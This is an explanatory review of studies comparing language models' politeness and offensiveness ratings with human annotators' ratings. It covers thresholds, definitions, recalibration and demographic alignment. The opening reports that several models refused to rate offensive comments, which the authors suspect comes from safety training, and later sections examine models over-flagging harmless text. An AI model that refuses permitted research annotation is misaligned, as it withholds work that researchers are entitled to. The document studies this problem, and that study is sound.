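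Six of the nine models gave invalid answers, such as refusals, more often for offensiveness than for politeness. Mistral 7B, for example, gave no valid rating for 4.3% of the comments it was asked to rate for offensiveness and 0.4% of the emails it was asked to rate for politeness. The other three models almost never gave invalid answers for either label. Sun and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause. If a model refuses to rate the most offensive comments, the remaining ones vary less in offensiveness, which further lowers the correlation between its ratings and people's.

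Mehrotra and colleagues asked eight newer models nearly the same questions the raters had answered. They measured how far each model's average was from the human average within groups of raters, such as women or people with a college degree. The table gives the mean error in percentage points, first zero-shot and then with ten labelled examples in the prompt.

| Model | Politeness, zero-shot | Offensiveness, zero-shot | Politeness, ten examples | Offensiveness, ten examples |
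|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.6 | 15.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 37.7 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 | 45.9 | 9.5 | 21.2 |

With zero-shot prompts, seven of the eight models were closer to human ratings on politeness than on offensiveness. The median error was 7 points for politeness and 24 for offensiveness. Human disagreement can't explain this gap, because individual raters' differences mostly cancel out in a group's average. A narrow spread of ratings can't explain it either, because it lowers correlations but doesn't shift averages.

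Mehrotra and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. The first is that offensiveness had a lower base rate in their sample (32% compared with 44%), which can account for a few points. For example, a model that found 90% of positives and wrongly flagged 30% of negatives would overestimate the share of positives by 17 points at the lower base rate and 12 at the higher. The second is that offensiveness is more subjective and depends more on social setting, so models trained on different texts differ more from people. The personal remainders are similar in size, which gives this explanation only slight support.

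Another possible explanation is that some models called too many comments offensive. The base rates imply that the researchers converted the scores to yes-or-no labels. If they did, a model could underestimate offensiveness by at most about 32 points and overestimate it by at most about 68. The errors of Sonnet, Llama and Mistral would then be too large to be underestimates, and Mistral, with an error of 67.3, must have called nearly all the comments offensive.

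With ten examples, the median error for offensiveness fell from 24 points to 10, and four of the eight models had a smaller error on offensiveness than on politeness. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model what an insult is, but they do show it how high people's scores usually are. The zero-shot gap therefore probably comes mostly from the threshold at which models start to call a comment offensive.

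Comparing averages is also a lenient test, because a model can rate half the emails too high and half too low and still get the average right. A program that ignores the text can do the same if it happens to label the right share of emails as positive. On this evidence, models match people's average politeness ratings better when they have no examples, but they may not be better at telling which emails are polite.

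### What each judgement depends on

Sun and colleagues describe politeness as a matter of status and social distance, and offensiveness as the violation of social norms. A brusque email can be impolite without offending anyone, so the two labels are not opposites. Offensiveness often has visible cues, such as slurs, insults and threats. Politeness has some too, such as "thanks" and "sorry", but how much politeness a message needs depends on facts that may not be in the message.

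The standard account of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it as a book in 1987. They start from "face", a person's public self-image. Requests and criticism threaten face, and speakers can soften the threat in several ways. The table uses invented examples of someone asking for an overdue report.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
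| Bald on-record | States the request directly | "Send me the report by five." |
| Positive politeness | Shows liking or common purpose | "Your last report was great. Let's get this one out by five!" |
| Negative politeness | Reduces the imposition | "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly send the report by five?" |
| Off-record | Hints, so that the speaker can deny having asked | "The client is calling at five and I still have nothing to show them." |

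"Positive" and "negative" here refer to the listener's wish for approval and wish to be left alone, so negative politeness is not rudeness. Brown and Levinson describe the weight of a threat to face as a sum:

weight = social distance + listener's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

A speaker is likely to use more softening when the threat is greater. For example, the threat in the email "Please send me the revised figures by noon. Thanks." can be estimated by scoring distance, the recipient's power over the sender and the imposition from 0 to 3 each, then adding the scores. If a manager sends it to an analyst on the same team, the scores might be 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. "Please" and "thanks" are enough for such a small request, and the email seems polite. If the analyst sends it to the manager, the power score rises to 3 and the total to 5. The analyst is now setting a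 deadline for someone who normally sets the analyst's deadlines, so the same words seem curt.

In POPQUORN, raters imagined that each email came from "a colleague", which could mean either person, so an email's average score may mix ratings for two situations. Something like this may have happened with "No, tell her that it is off of Buffalo Speedway", which Mehrotra and colleagues give as an example of disagreement. Three of its seven raters gave it a 1 and two gave it a 5. It is phrased as an order, but it would be an ordinary reply to a question about directions.

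Mehrotra and colleagues also looked for themes in texts that GPT-5.2 and people rated differently. All their examples appear to be emails or short personal messages.

| Theme | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Request for action | 28% |
| Sharing emotions or personal connections | 21% |
| Judging the quality of something | 14% |
| Encouragement or support | 10% |
| Travel plans | 7% |

Politeness theory would predict requests at the top of this list, and criticism and personal questions can threaten face too. But the percentages come from only about 29 texts, eight of them requests, and requests are common in office email anyway. The list also doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 rated these texts as more or less polite than people did. Requests for information were also the most common theme among emails that raters aged 50 and over scored differently from younger raters, so people probably disagree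 with each other about some of these texts too.

### A test of a politeness judge

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested how well a language model could identify the four strategies. They started with 13 remarks by AI agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a wolf. Another model rewrote each remark in all four strategies, and two researchers labelled the resulting 52 items without seeing the intended strategy.

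The researchers chose the same label for 43 of the 52 items. On those 43, the judge model agreed with them 91% of the time (kappa 0.88). This is an easy test because it leaves out the nine items on which they disagreed, and because the rewriting model wrote each text to use a particular strategy. On all 52 items, the judge's label matched the intended strategy 87% of the time.

The judge did worse on 135 pieces of feedback from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025). People and models had written the feedback in reply to someone who wanted an opinion on, for example, a presentation or a cake. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion on a scale of 0 to 3 hearts. The judge agreed with the study's labels on 70% of the items, with a kappa of 0.59. It identified all 31 bald remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones.

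Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what the human labellers knew. Zhao and Hawkins had two models draft the labels and then corrected them by hand. The speaker's true opinion was available throughout, but the judge saw only the words. "It was interesting" is an off-record criticism if the speaker gave the performance zero hearts. Even "The cookies tasted great" counts as off-record in this dataset, because the speaker gave the cookies one heart and wanted to be kind, though it would be a plain compliment from someone who loved them.

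This explanation fits the off-record remarks well, and nobody could reliably label "It was interesting" from the text alone. But the 13 missed off-record remarks make up only about a third of the judge's 40 or so errors. The judge also mislabelled about 30% of the 90 remarks labelled as positive or negative politeness. Some of those errors may come from replies that mix strategies, which Zhao and Hawkins say are common. Li and colleagues did not report a test in which the judge was also given the hearts. Such a test would show how much the missing information matters.

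Off-record remarks were also the hardest for the two researchers in the Werewolf test to identify. Both identified the intended strategy in all the bald rewrites, 92% of the positive ones, 77% of the negative ones and 69% of the off-record ones. They also agreed that only one of the 13 off-record rewrites kept the original meaning. In one case, an accusation that a player was protecting a wolf became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means."

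### Explicit and subtle abuse

Offensiveness also depends on missing context when the abuse is subtle. For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues had professional translators adapt 1,000 toxic or potentially toxic passages from Reddit into other languages, 28 in all. They added 50 to 100 culturally specific passages for each language other than English, without profanity so that a simple word search would not find them. Three people per language scored every passage for overall toxicity from 1 to 5 and for seven kinds of harm from 1 to 3.

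The researchers then gave ten language models the same guidelines in May 2024 and used weighted kappa to compare the models' scores with the raters' majority labels.

| Category | What raters looked for | Models' agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Insults and other negative content, including profanity | Higher |
| Violence | Threats, or praise of violence | Higher |
| Sexual content | References to sexual acts | Higher |
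| Self-harm | Calls for people to injure or kill themselves | Mixed, with Llama 3 models doing badly |
| Identity attack | Attacks on a group or its members, from stereotypes to slurs | Lower |
| Bias | Prejudice for or against a group, person or ideology | Lower |
| Microaggression | Subtle remarks such as "where are you really from?" | Lower for every model |
| Overall toxicity | The passage as a whole | Lower |

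Whether "Where are you really from?" is offensive depends on who is asking whom, and why, just as the politeness of a curt email does. The question can be small talk between two travellers or a suggestion that someone doesn't belong. Identity attack depends on context less consistently, since the category includes slurs and open hate speech as well as stereotypes. Models might do well on the slurs and badly on the rest, but a single score for the category wouldn't show the difference.

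Weighted kappa between human raters averaged 0.62, while GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the models, averaged about 0.40. This comparison favors the model, because it was measured against a majority label, while individual human raters were compared with each other. All ten models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to those of current models. The ranking of the categories is more likely than the scores to hold for newer models, but that also needs testing.

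A list of toxic words and phrases flagged only 24% of the toxic passages on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai, and almost none of the harmless ones. Its rate was about eight percentage points lower on the culturally specific passages than on the Reddit ones. A Thai reader, for example, may find criticism of the monarchy deeply offensive even if it contains no offensive words.

### Whether subtle abuse is only rarer or less reliably labelled

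Agreement on microaggressions could be low simply because people disagree about what a microaggression is, which limits how closely any model can match them. It could also be low because few passages contain one, which would lower kappa even for a decent model.

The evidence on human agreement counts against the first possibility. De Wynter and colleagues report that agreement among people was relatively even across categories, but agreement between models and people varied more. The raters could consult guidelines and a shared statement of values when in doubt, which probably helped them agree on the subtle categories, though the models also received the guidelines, with examples.

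Similar human agreement across categories doesn't rule out rarity as an explanation, though. When positives are rare, kappa falls much further for a labeller who produces many false positives than for one who produces few. If a careful rater and a model both find 90% of the positives, but the rater's specificity is 0.98 and the model's is 0.85, the model's kappa will drop more as positives become rarer.

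| Base rate | Careful rater's kappa | Model's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.48 |

The rater does nearly as well on the rare category as on the common one, while the model seems to fail on the rare one. Many models in the study raised false alarms. For example, Gemma 2B scored about 40% of the harmless passages as harmful. Rarity could therefore explain part of the gap between microaggressions and categories such as insults.

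A shortage of harmful passages can't easily explain all of the disagreement. It doesn't affect the share of harmless passages that a model wrongly flags, yet de Wynter and colleagues found that false alarms were most evident for microaggression, bias and identity attack, the same categories in which agreement was lowest. Models also tended to score a harm as either absent or explicit, skipping the middle score on the three-point scales, which was meant for passages that are harmful only in context. Difficulty in judging context would produce this pattern, but a shortage of harmful passages would not.

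## The definition and threshold that a model applies

Even when raters agree among themselves, a model can disagree with them for two reasons. It may define the label differently, so that "toxic" covers different texts for the model than for the raters. Or it may use the same definition with a different threshold, applying the label at a lower or higher level of toxicity.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) illustrates a difference of definition with the message "you are awful at this". In an online game, the message is toxic under a rule against insulting other players. It is not hateful under a rule about hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group, such as people of one religion. Changing the threshold can't turn one rule into the other, because the two rules rank messages differently. A furious insult to a teammate is worse than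 a mildly prejudiced remark under the gaming rule, but only the remark counts under the hate speech rule.

A model that differs from the raters only in its threshold still ranks the texts in the same order as they do. The table compares the model from the earlier example, which always scores one point higher than the raters, with a model that ranks the same four comments in a different order from the raters.

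| | Scores | Correlation with raters | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |
| Severe model | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reordering model | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The two models have the same exact agreement and mean absolute error, but only the severe model's scores are easy to correct. Subtracting one point from each of them gives perfect agreement with the raters, whereas adding or subtracting a constant can't fix the order of the other model's scores. Yes-or-no labels can make the reordering model look better. If a score of 3 or more counts as offensive, the severe model wrongly flags the second comment, while the reordering model matches the raters on all four.

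### Definition-specific familiarity

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova and colleagues tested whether a model labels texts better when its own definition is close to the task's. Nine models, all since superseded, each labeled 1,000 texts from each of six datasets with different definitions of toxicity, hate speech or offensive language.

Their measure, definition-specific familiarity, needs no labelled texts. The researchers give a model the name of a concept and ask it to describe, in its own words, what content qualifies. A sentence encoder, which is a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, then converts both this description and the dataset's definition. If the two lists are the vectors a and b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

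familiarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers averaged the scores from six encoders, which ranked the pairs of models and datasets in nearly the same order.

Models' familiarity with the definitions had a raw correlation of 0.74 with zero-shot accuracy, but much of this came from differences between datasets. Models did well on the gaming dataset and badly on the forum comments, regardless of familiarity. Subtracting each dataset's average from both familiarity and accuracy removes such differences, and the partial correlation was then 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62).

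Casanova and colleagues also checked whether models did better on texts they had memorised. They showed a model the first 40% of a text, asked it to continue, and compared the continuation with the real ending in three ways. After the same adjustment for datasets, the correlations with accuracy were between −0.15 and −0.19, so there was no sign that memorisation helped. But the models had memorised little. On one measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the dataset averages were between 0.001 and 0.084, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has memorised a dataset.

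### What 54 pairs can show

A correlation of 0.41 means that familiarity accounts for about 17% (0.41²) of the variation in accuracy within datasets. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the more familiar of two randomly chosen models will also be the more accurate about 63% of the time. Checking familiarity takes little effort, but it can't replace a test on labelled texts.

The evidence is also weaker than 54 independent pairs would provide, because only nine models produced the pairs. The published interval matches the standard formula's result for 54 independent pairs. If each model's six results repeated one another, there would be only nine independent points, and the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.84. The correct interval is probably wider than the published one and narrower than this.

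The correlation also doesn't show that a closer definition causes better labelling. A more capable model may write fuller descriptions and make fewer mistakes without one causing the other. Adjusting for the dataset doesn't rule this out. Subtracting each model's own average as well would help, because it would test whether a model labels better than usual when the definition is closer than usual to its own. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a model might do better with a familiar definition because it applies a better threshold, not because it understands the concept better.

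Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a causal claim would require changing a model's familiarity while holding other things fixed. They found a similar partial correlation, 0.34, for irony and subjectivity, but 18 pairs are too few to rule out a correlation of zero.

### Correct and mismatched definitions in the prompt

If a model starts with the wrong definition, the obvious remedy is to put the right one in the prompt. Casanova and colleagues measured how well fuller prompts work by the rescue rate, which is the share of zero-shot errors that they correct:

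rescue rate = P(correct with fuller prompt | wrong zero-shot)

The overall rate was 34.8%, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small. These figures pool prompts that contained the right definition or labelled examples with prompts that contained another dataset's definition. The mismatched prompts made up at least half of the attempts, so the right definition might do much better on its own.

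The paper's other results suggest that it didn't. Adding the right definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With yes-or-no labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5% of the labels became right and 4.8% became wrong. The definition therefore corrected 6.5 of the original 19.7 percentage points of error, a rescue rate of 33%, but it also created about three new errors for every four it corrected.

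Each answer also included the model's confidence, from 0 to 100. Fuller prompts corrected 52% of errors with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 21% of those with a confidence above 90. In a separate test on six models, three rounds of correction (examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider) corrected 18.7% of errors. The models had access to their earlier answers in that test, which may have made repeating those answers more likely.

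Some of these persistent errors may come from the human labels rather than the models, because raters can disagree about a comment or mislabel it. The rescue rate doesn't separate these cases from failures to follow instructions.

The researchers then supplied the wrong definition on purpose. They applied each of the six definitions below to datasets with a different one.

| Definition in the prompt | What it covers | Accuracy | Change in share flagged (points) | Mean confidence |
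|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Hatred or insults aimed at a group | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech | Threats or demeaning language about identity | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| GameTox toxicity | Hate, threats, extremism and insults to players | 79.6% | +0.5 | 86.5 |
| OLID offensive language | Insults, threats and swearing | 81.9% | +5.1 | 89.1 |
| General toxicity | Rude comments likely to make someone leave | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0 |
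| Gaming toxicity | Open and veiled insults in game chat | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5 |

The models flagged fewer texts under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 87.0 with no definition to 88.1 with the right one. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure. That seems a little harsh, because nothing in the prompt shows that the definition is wrong for the dataset, and a person who carefully applied the wrong definition would probably feel just as sure. Still, a researcher can't use high confidence as evidence that the prompt contains the right definition.

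The Fox News definition's 0.6-point lead over the matching definitions, which averaged 82.0%, is probably an artefact. The average for a mismatched definition leaves out the dataset that the definition came from, and the Fox News comments were among the hardest to label. For six of the models, leaving them out raises average zero-shot accuracy by about 1.8 points, which is more than the lead.

On the Fox News comments, which raters had labelled for hate speech, accuracy averaged 78.4% with the Twitter definition of hate speech and 61.6% with the gaming definition. The gaming definition covers messages like "you are awful at this", which the hate speech labels exclude.

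### Recalibration on a small human sample

A threshold is easier to correct than a definition. Recalibration adjusts a model's scores, or the cut-off applied to them, to fit a small sample of human labels. The simplest method is to subtract the average difference between the model's scores and the raters'. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, 100 texts are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.2 points. For a model that uses only the middle of the scale, a researcher can fit a line instead:

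adjusted score = a + b × model's score

For yes-or-no labels, the researcher can set the cut-off on the model's scores so that the model flags the same share of texts as the raters. This needs a larger sample if the label is rare, because the right cut-off then depends on a handful of positives. If the model has only answered "yes" or "no", the researcher must ask it again for a rating or a probability to use as the score.

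Recalibrating a model's scores with a single cut-off, or a line with a positive slope, can't change the order of the texts or separate two texts with the same score, so it can't correct errors that come from a particular feature of the text. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found such errors in the Civil Comments data. Human raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27%. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no "you" or similar word, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

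Yue then set the cut-offs so that each model flagged only as many comments as the raters did. All seven models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

A model that treats "you" as a sign of toxicity can change what a researcher concludes about online arguments. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so the model's labels will make threads appear to get more toxic as they go on. The share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies under the raters' labels, but rose by 0.93 points under Haiku's. On a 5% sample, recalibrated ratings from Haiku still showed a rise of 0.23 points, while the raters' labels showed a fall of 0.16 points.

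The recalibrated Haiku agreed with the raters better than Gemma 3 27B did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but Gemma's labels showed the correct fall. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects for known error rates, made the result worse by raising Haiku's original figure from 0.93 to 2.02. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which enlarges a trend whether or not the trend is real.

### Models that err in opposite directions

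Haiku and Sonnet flagged too much, and so did GPT-5 mini in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), where it labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hate and 270 hateful ones as harmless. But some models flag too little. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), a study of models as labellers of civic discourse, compared three small open models on tweets that people had labelled. The false benign rate is the share of harmful tweets that a model misses, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless tweets that it flags.

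| Label | Model | False benign rate | False alarm rate | Separation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr 7B | 0.316 | 0.239 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Hate speech | Mistral 7B | 0.051 | 0.604 | 1.37 | −0.26 |
| Hate speech | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.065 | 0.533 | 1.43 | −0.08 |
| Offensive | Zephyr 7B | 0.729 | 0.031 | 1.26 | 1.87 |
| Offensive | Mistral 7B | 0.312 | 0.165 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
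| Offensive | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.263 | 0.181 | 1.55 | 0.91 |

Mistral flagged 60% of the tweets that were not hateful, while Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive ones. The last two columns, which are not in Kotte's paper, use signal detection theory to separate a labeller's skill from its readiness to say yes. The theory assumes that every tweet has an internal score, and that the scores of harmful and harmless tweets follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

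separation = z(1 − false benign rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The threshold is −z(false alarm rate), which is how far the cut-off lies above the average harmless tweet.

On these figures, the models differ far more in threshold than in their ability to tell harmful tweets from harmless ones. With Zephyr's threshold for hate speech, Mistral would flag 24% of the harmless tweets instead of 60%, and would miss about 25% of the hateful ones. The calculation depends on the assumption of bell curves, which one pair of error rates can't test. The prompts also didn't define the label, so part of the difference could come from the models' definitions.

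Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, exactly the true share, because its false positives and false negatives happened to cancel out. It still got more than a quarter of the tweets wrong. If only 5% of the tweets were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 26%.

Kotte recommends checking the direction of a model's errors on 50 to 100 human-labelled texts before using it on the rest. That many texts are enough to catch errors as large as Mistral's. With 50 harmless tweets, an observed false alarm rate of 60% would have a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 73%.

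### Sexism in Arabic comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found that models with similar overall scores made opposite errors. Their dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist towards women. The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Terra with two encoders, AraBERT and MARBERT, which are smaller language models they had fine-tuned (trained further) on part of the labelled data.

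GPT-5.6 Terra's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) was 0.799 on the 1,347 test comments, compared with 0.771 for AraBERT. But GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 25% more comments sexist than the raters' majority did. Per run, it wrongly flagged about 206 comments and missed 64. The encoders flagged about as many comments as the majority did, but they flagged 78–80% of the comments that all three raters found sexist, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

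The researchers sorted 245 of the errors by content. Of the 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation, and another 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. All three raters had judged 23 of the 35 advice comments not sexist.

Both encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. Twenty of these prescribed roles for women or expressed benevolent sexism, which presents a restriction as praise or protection. The guidelines give the example of a woman as a jewel whom a man must guard. Another 21 were longer comments that contained a sexist generalisation. Such comments have few obvious cues, which may be why a model trained on a few thousand examples misses them.

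The study also tested the effect of the definition. GPT-5.6 Terra produced 238 false positives per run when the prompt described sexism without mentioning women, and 206 when it used the raters' own definition. Recall barely changed. With the raters' definition, the model almost stopped flagging criticism of men, but it still made errors on religious advice.

Some of the remaining errors seem to come from a low threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one of the three Moroccan raters had called sexist. These count as errors under a majority vote, even though one rater agreed with the model. The raters' thresholds also differed. They labelled 35%, 53% and 54% of the test comments sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the rater who used the label least on 73% of comments, and with the other two on 83% and 85%.

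But the prompt also left out part of the raters' guidelines. It gave GPT-5.6 Terra only the definition, while the raters also had examples of comments that were *not* sexist, including criticism of a particular woman for reasons unrelated to her gender. Of the 89 false positives, 12 were attacks on one woman. Bazaid and Zubiaga did not test whether the full guidelines would have prevented these errors.

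### Whether safety training causes over-flagging

Developers train chatbots to avoid producing harmful content, which could also make a model quick to label other people's texts harmful. It may err on the side of flagging a harmless joke rather than missing a slur. Lenient models are consistent with this explanation, because models differ in how much safety training they receive. Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily trained on preferences between answers, but such training can reward helpfulness without teaching much about safety.

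The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that Flan-T5 and OPT-IML tend to label text as abusive too rarely. These older models learned to follow instructions from large collections of language tasks, so this tendency fits the safety explanation, but the survey attributes it to training data in which most examples were negative.

When Kotte told the three models in a prompt that they were deeply committed to safety and avoiding harm, all of them labelled slightly fewer tweets hateful. Mistral's share fell from 75.2% to 70.0%. This is only weak evidence against the idea that safety training makes models label more tweets hateful, because a sentence in a prompt is not the same as training, and the prompt also mentioned fairness.

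Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven models on harmless comments and found that commercial models wrongly flagged fewer of them than open models did. If safety training were the main cause of over-flagging, commercial models would be expected to over-flag more, because their developers probably do at least as much safety training. However, larger models also over-flagged less than smaller ones from the same group, so greater capability could hide an effect of safety training.

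Models also flag harmless comments that contain no offensive terms. Such comments made up about half of GPT-4o's false positives, although they were much more common than harmless comments with offensive terms, and the model flagged them at a lower rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. This error and Haiku's errors on comments with "you" suggest that models have learned to associate certain features with abuse. Safety training could strengthen these associations, but ordinary text could also teach them, since insults often address someone directly.

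None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training, because the models differ in size, pretraining text and later training all at once. A proper test would give the same definition and texts to one model before and after safety training, then compare the two versions' false alarm rates and how they rank the texts. If safety training only lowered the threshold, false alarms would rise but the ranking would stay the same.

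## Which groups of raters models agree with

A model can agree closely with the average rating and still agree more with some groups of raters than with others. Of the Black, Asian and white people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN, about 79% were white. A model could therefore come close to the overall average while differing greatly from the ratings of Black or Asian people.

### Race and gender in POPQUORN

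Sun and colleagues compared nine models' ratings with each group's average rating. On politeness, all nine were closer to white raters than to Black or Asian raters. On offensiveness, six were significantly further from Black raters than from white ones, two showed no clear difference, and one was closer to Black raters. Five models were closer to women than to men on politeness, but only by 0.02 to 0.07 points on the five-point scale.

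*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual raters from the same dataset, using three ratings per text. Both models' ratings were further from those of Black raters than from those of white raters, by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. Neither model's ratings were significantly closer to women's or to men's. The two studies' results match on race and differ only on gender. That difference may be minor, because the gaps Sun and colleagues found between men and women are small enough for a study with fewer ratings to miss.

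The race gap in the first study is hard to interpret because the group averages come from very different numbers of ratings. A typical comment had about 6.4 ratings from white raters, while comments seen by Black raters had about 1.6 ratings from Black raters. If race made no difference to anyone's opinion and a model predicted the whole pool's average perfectly, the personal remainders estimated earlier for offensiveness would still put the model about 0.33 points from the average of 6.4 ratings and 0.66 points from the average of 1.6. For a model whose own errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the gap between the two groups would be about 0.2 points. Sun and colleagues measured gaps from −0.07 to 0.32 for offensiveness, so the uneven numbers of ratings alone could produce most of them.

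### Why internal disagreement lowers agreement

Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the models with one rating at a time, but disagreement within a group can also create a gap. If a model gives a text the rating m, its average squared distance from the members of a group is

mean squared distance = (m − μ)² + σ²

Here μ is the group's average opinion of the text and σ² is the variance of those opinions. The model's answer affects only the first term. Suppose two groups both rate a comment 2 on average, with a variance of 0.8 in one group and 1.4 in the other. A model that answers 2.5 has a mean squared distance of 1.05 from the first group and 1.65 from the second, although it is equally far from both averages. A model that answered exactly 2 would still appear to agree more with the first group.

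With yes-or-no labels, disagreement within a group lowers the highest agreement any model can reach with that group, as it does for a whole pool of raters. A model can still agree more with the more divided group if its labels are far enough from the other group's average.

When researchers compare a model with the average of n ratings, the second term becomes σ²/n, so a group with few raters per text is also at a disadvantage. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) checked how much this matters by testing 23 open models on POPQUORN and on ratings of how intimate tweets were. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the spread of answers in each group, rather than using averages. Models trained to follow instructions were closer to white raters than to Black raters by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving 19% of the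 answers by one point. The gap shrank when the researchers matched the numbers of raters, but these models were still closest to white raters, so uneven numbers explain only part of the gap. Differences between men and women were below 0.01.

Overly severe ratings by models probably don't explain the remaining difference in agreement on offensiveness. Black raters gave the comments an average score of 2.10 and white raters 1.87, so a model that rated everything too high should be closer to Black raters' average.

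### Agreement across five datasets

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such gaps appear outside POPQUORN. The study combined five datasets on offensiveness and hate speech, with 219,359 ratings in all, and gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions as the raters. The models' correlations with the average ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. The 2025 published version added a small open model, Solar, whose correlation was only 0.24 on one dataset.

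The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with the average rating of each group.

| Dataset | Ratings | All raters | Men | Women | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 4,417 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 12,088 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
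| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 109,349 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Only the gap between Black and white raters was in the same direction in all five datasets. The models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the fifth. GPT-4o mini and Gemini agreed slightly more with Hispanic raters than with white raters in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but less in the other two datasets that identified Hispanic raters.

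These correlations also depend on how many ratings each average contains. If individual Black and white raters in POPQUORN are equally reliable, the highest possible correlation is about 0.85 with the white average and 0.63 with the Black average. Dividing GPT-4o mini's correlations by these maximums gives 0.79 for white raters and 0.67 for Black raters, which reduces the gap from 0.25 to 0.12. How the ratings are combined also matters. With majority votes instead of averages, Gemini's correlations in Annotators with Attitudes were 0.85 for Black raters and 0.84 for white raters.

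### What else predicts a match

Alipour and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict whether GPT-4o mini would give exactly the same label as an individual rater, which it did about 60% of the time. With only the rater's gender, the rater's ethnicity and the dataset as predictors, the regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, a measure of how much better it fits than a regression with no predictors. Gender and ethnicity alone would explain even less, since this figure includes differences between datasets.

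The researchers then added three possible confounders, which are other factors that could make a model seem to favour a group.

| Factor | Measure | Effect on matches |
|---|---|---|
| Text difficulty | How evenly raters' labels are spread | Fewer |
| Rater sensitivity | How offensive the rater finds the text compared with its other raters | More |
| Group agreement | How close the rater's label is to the average of the rater's own group | More |

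Pseudo-R² rose to 0.213. Difficulty was by far the strongest of the three confounders. It is the label entropy that Brown and colleagues used, apart from a constant, so part of its effect is arithmetic. The second regression also included the offensiveness label, which had the largest coefficient, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the confounders.

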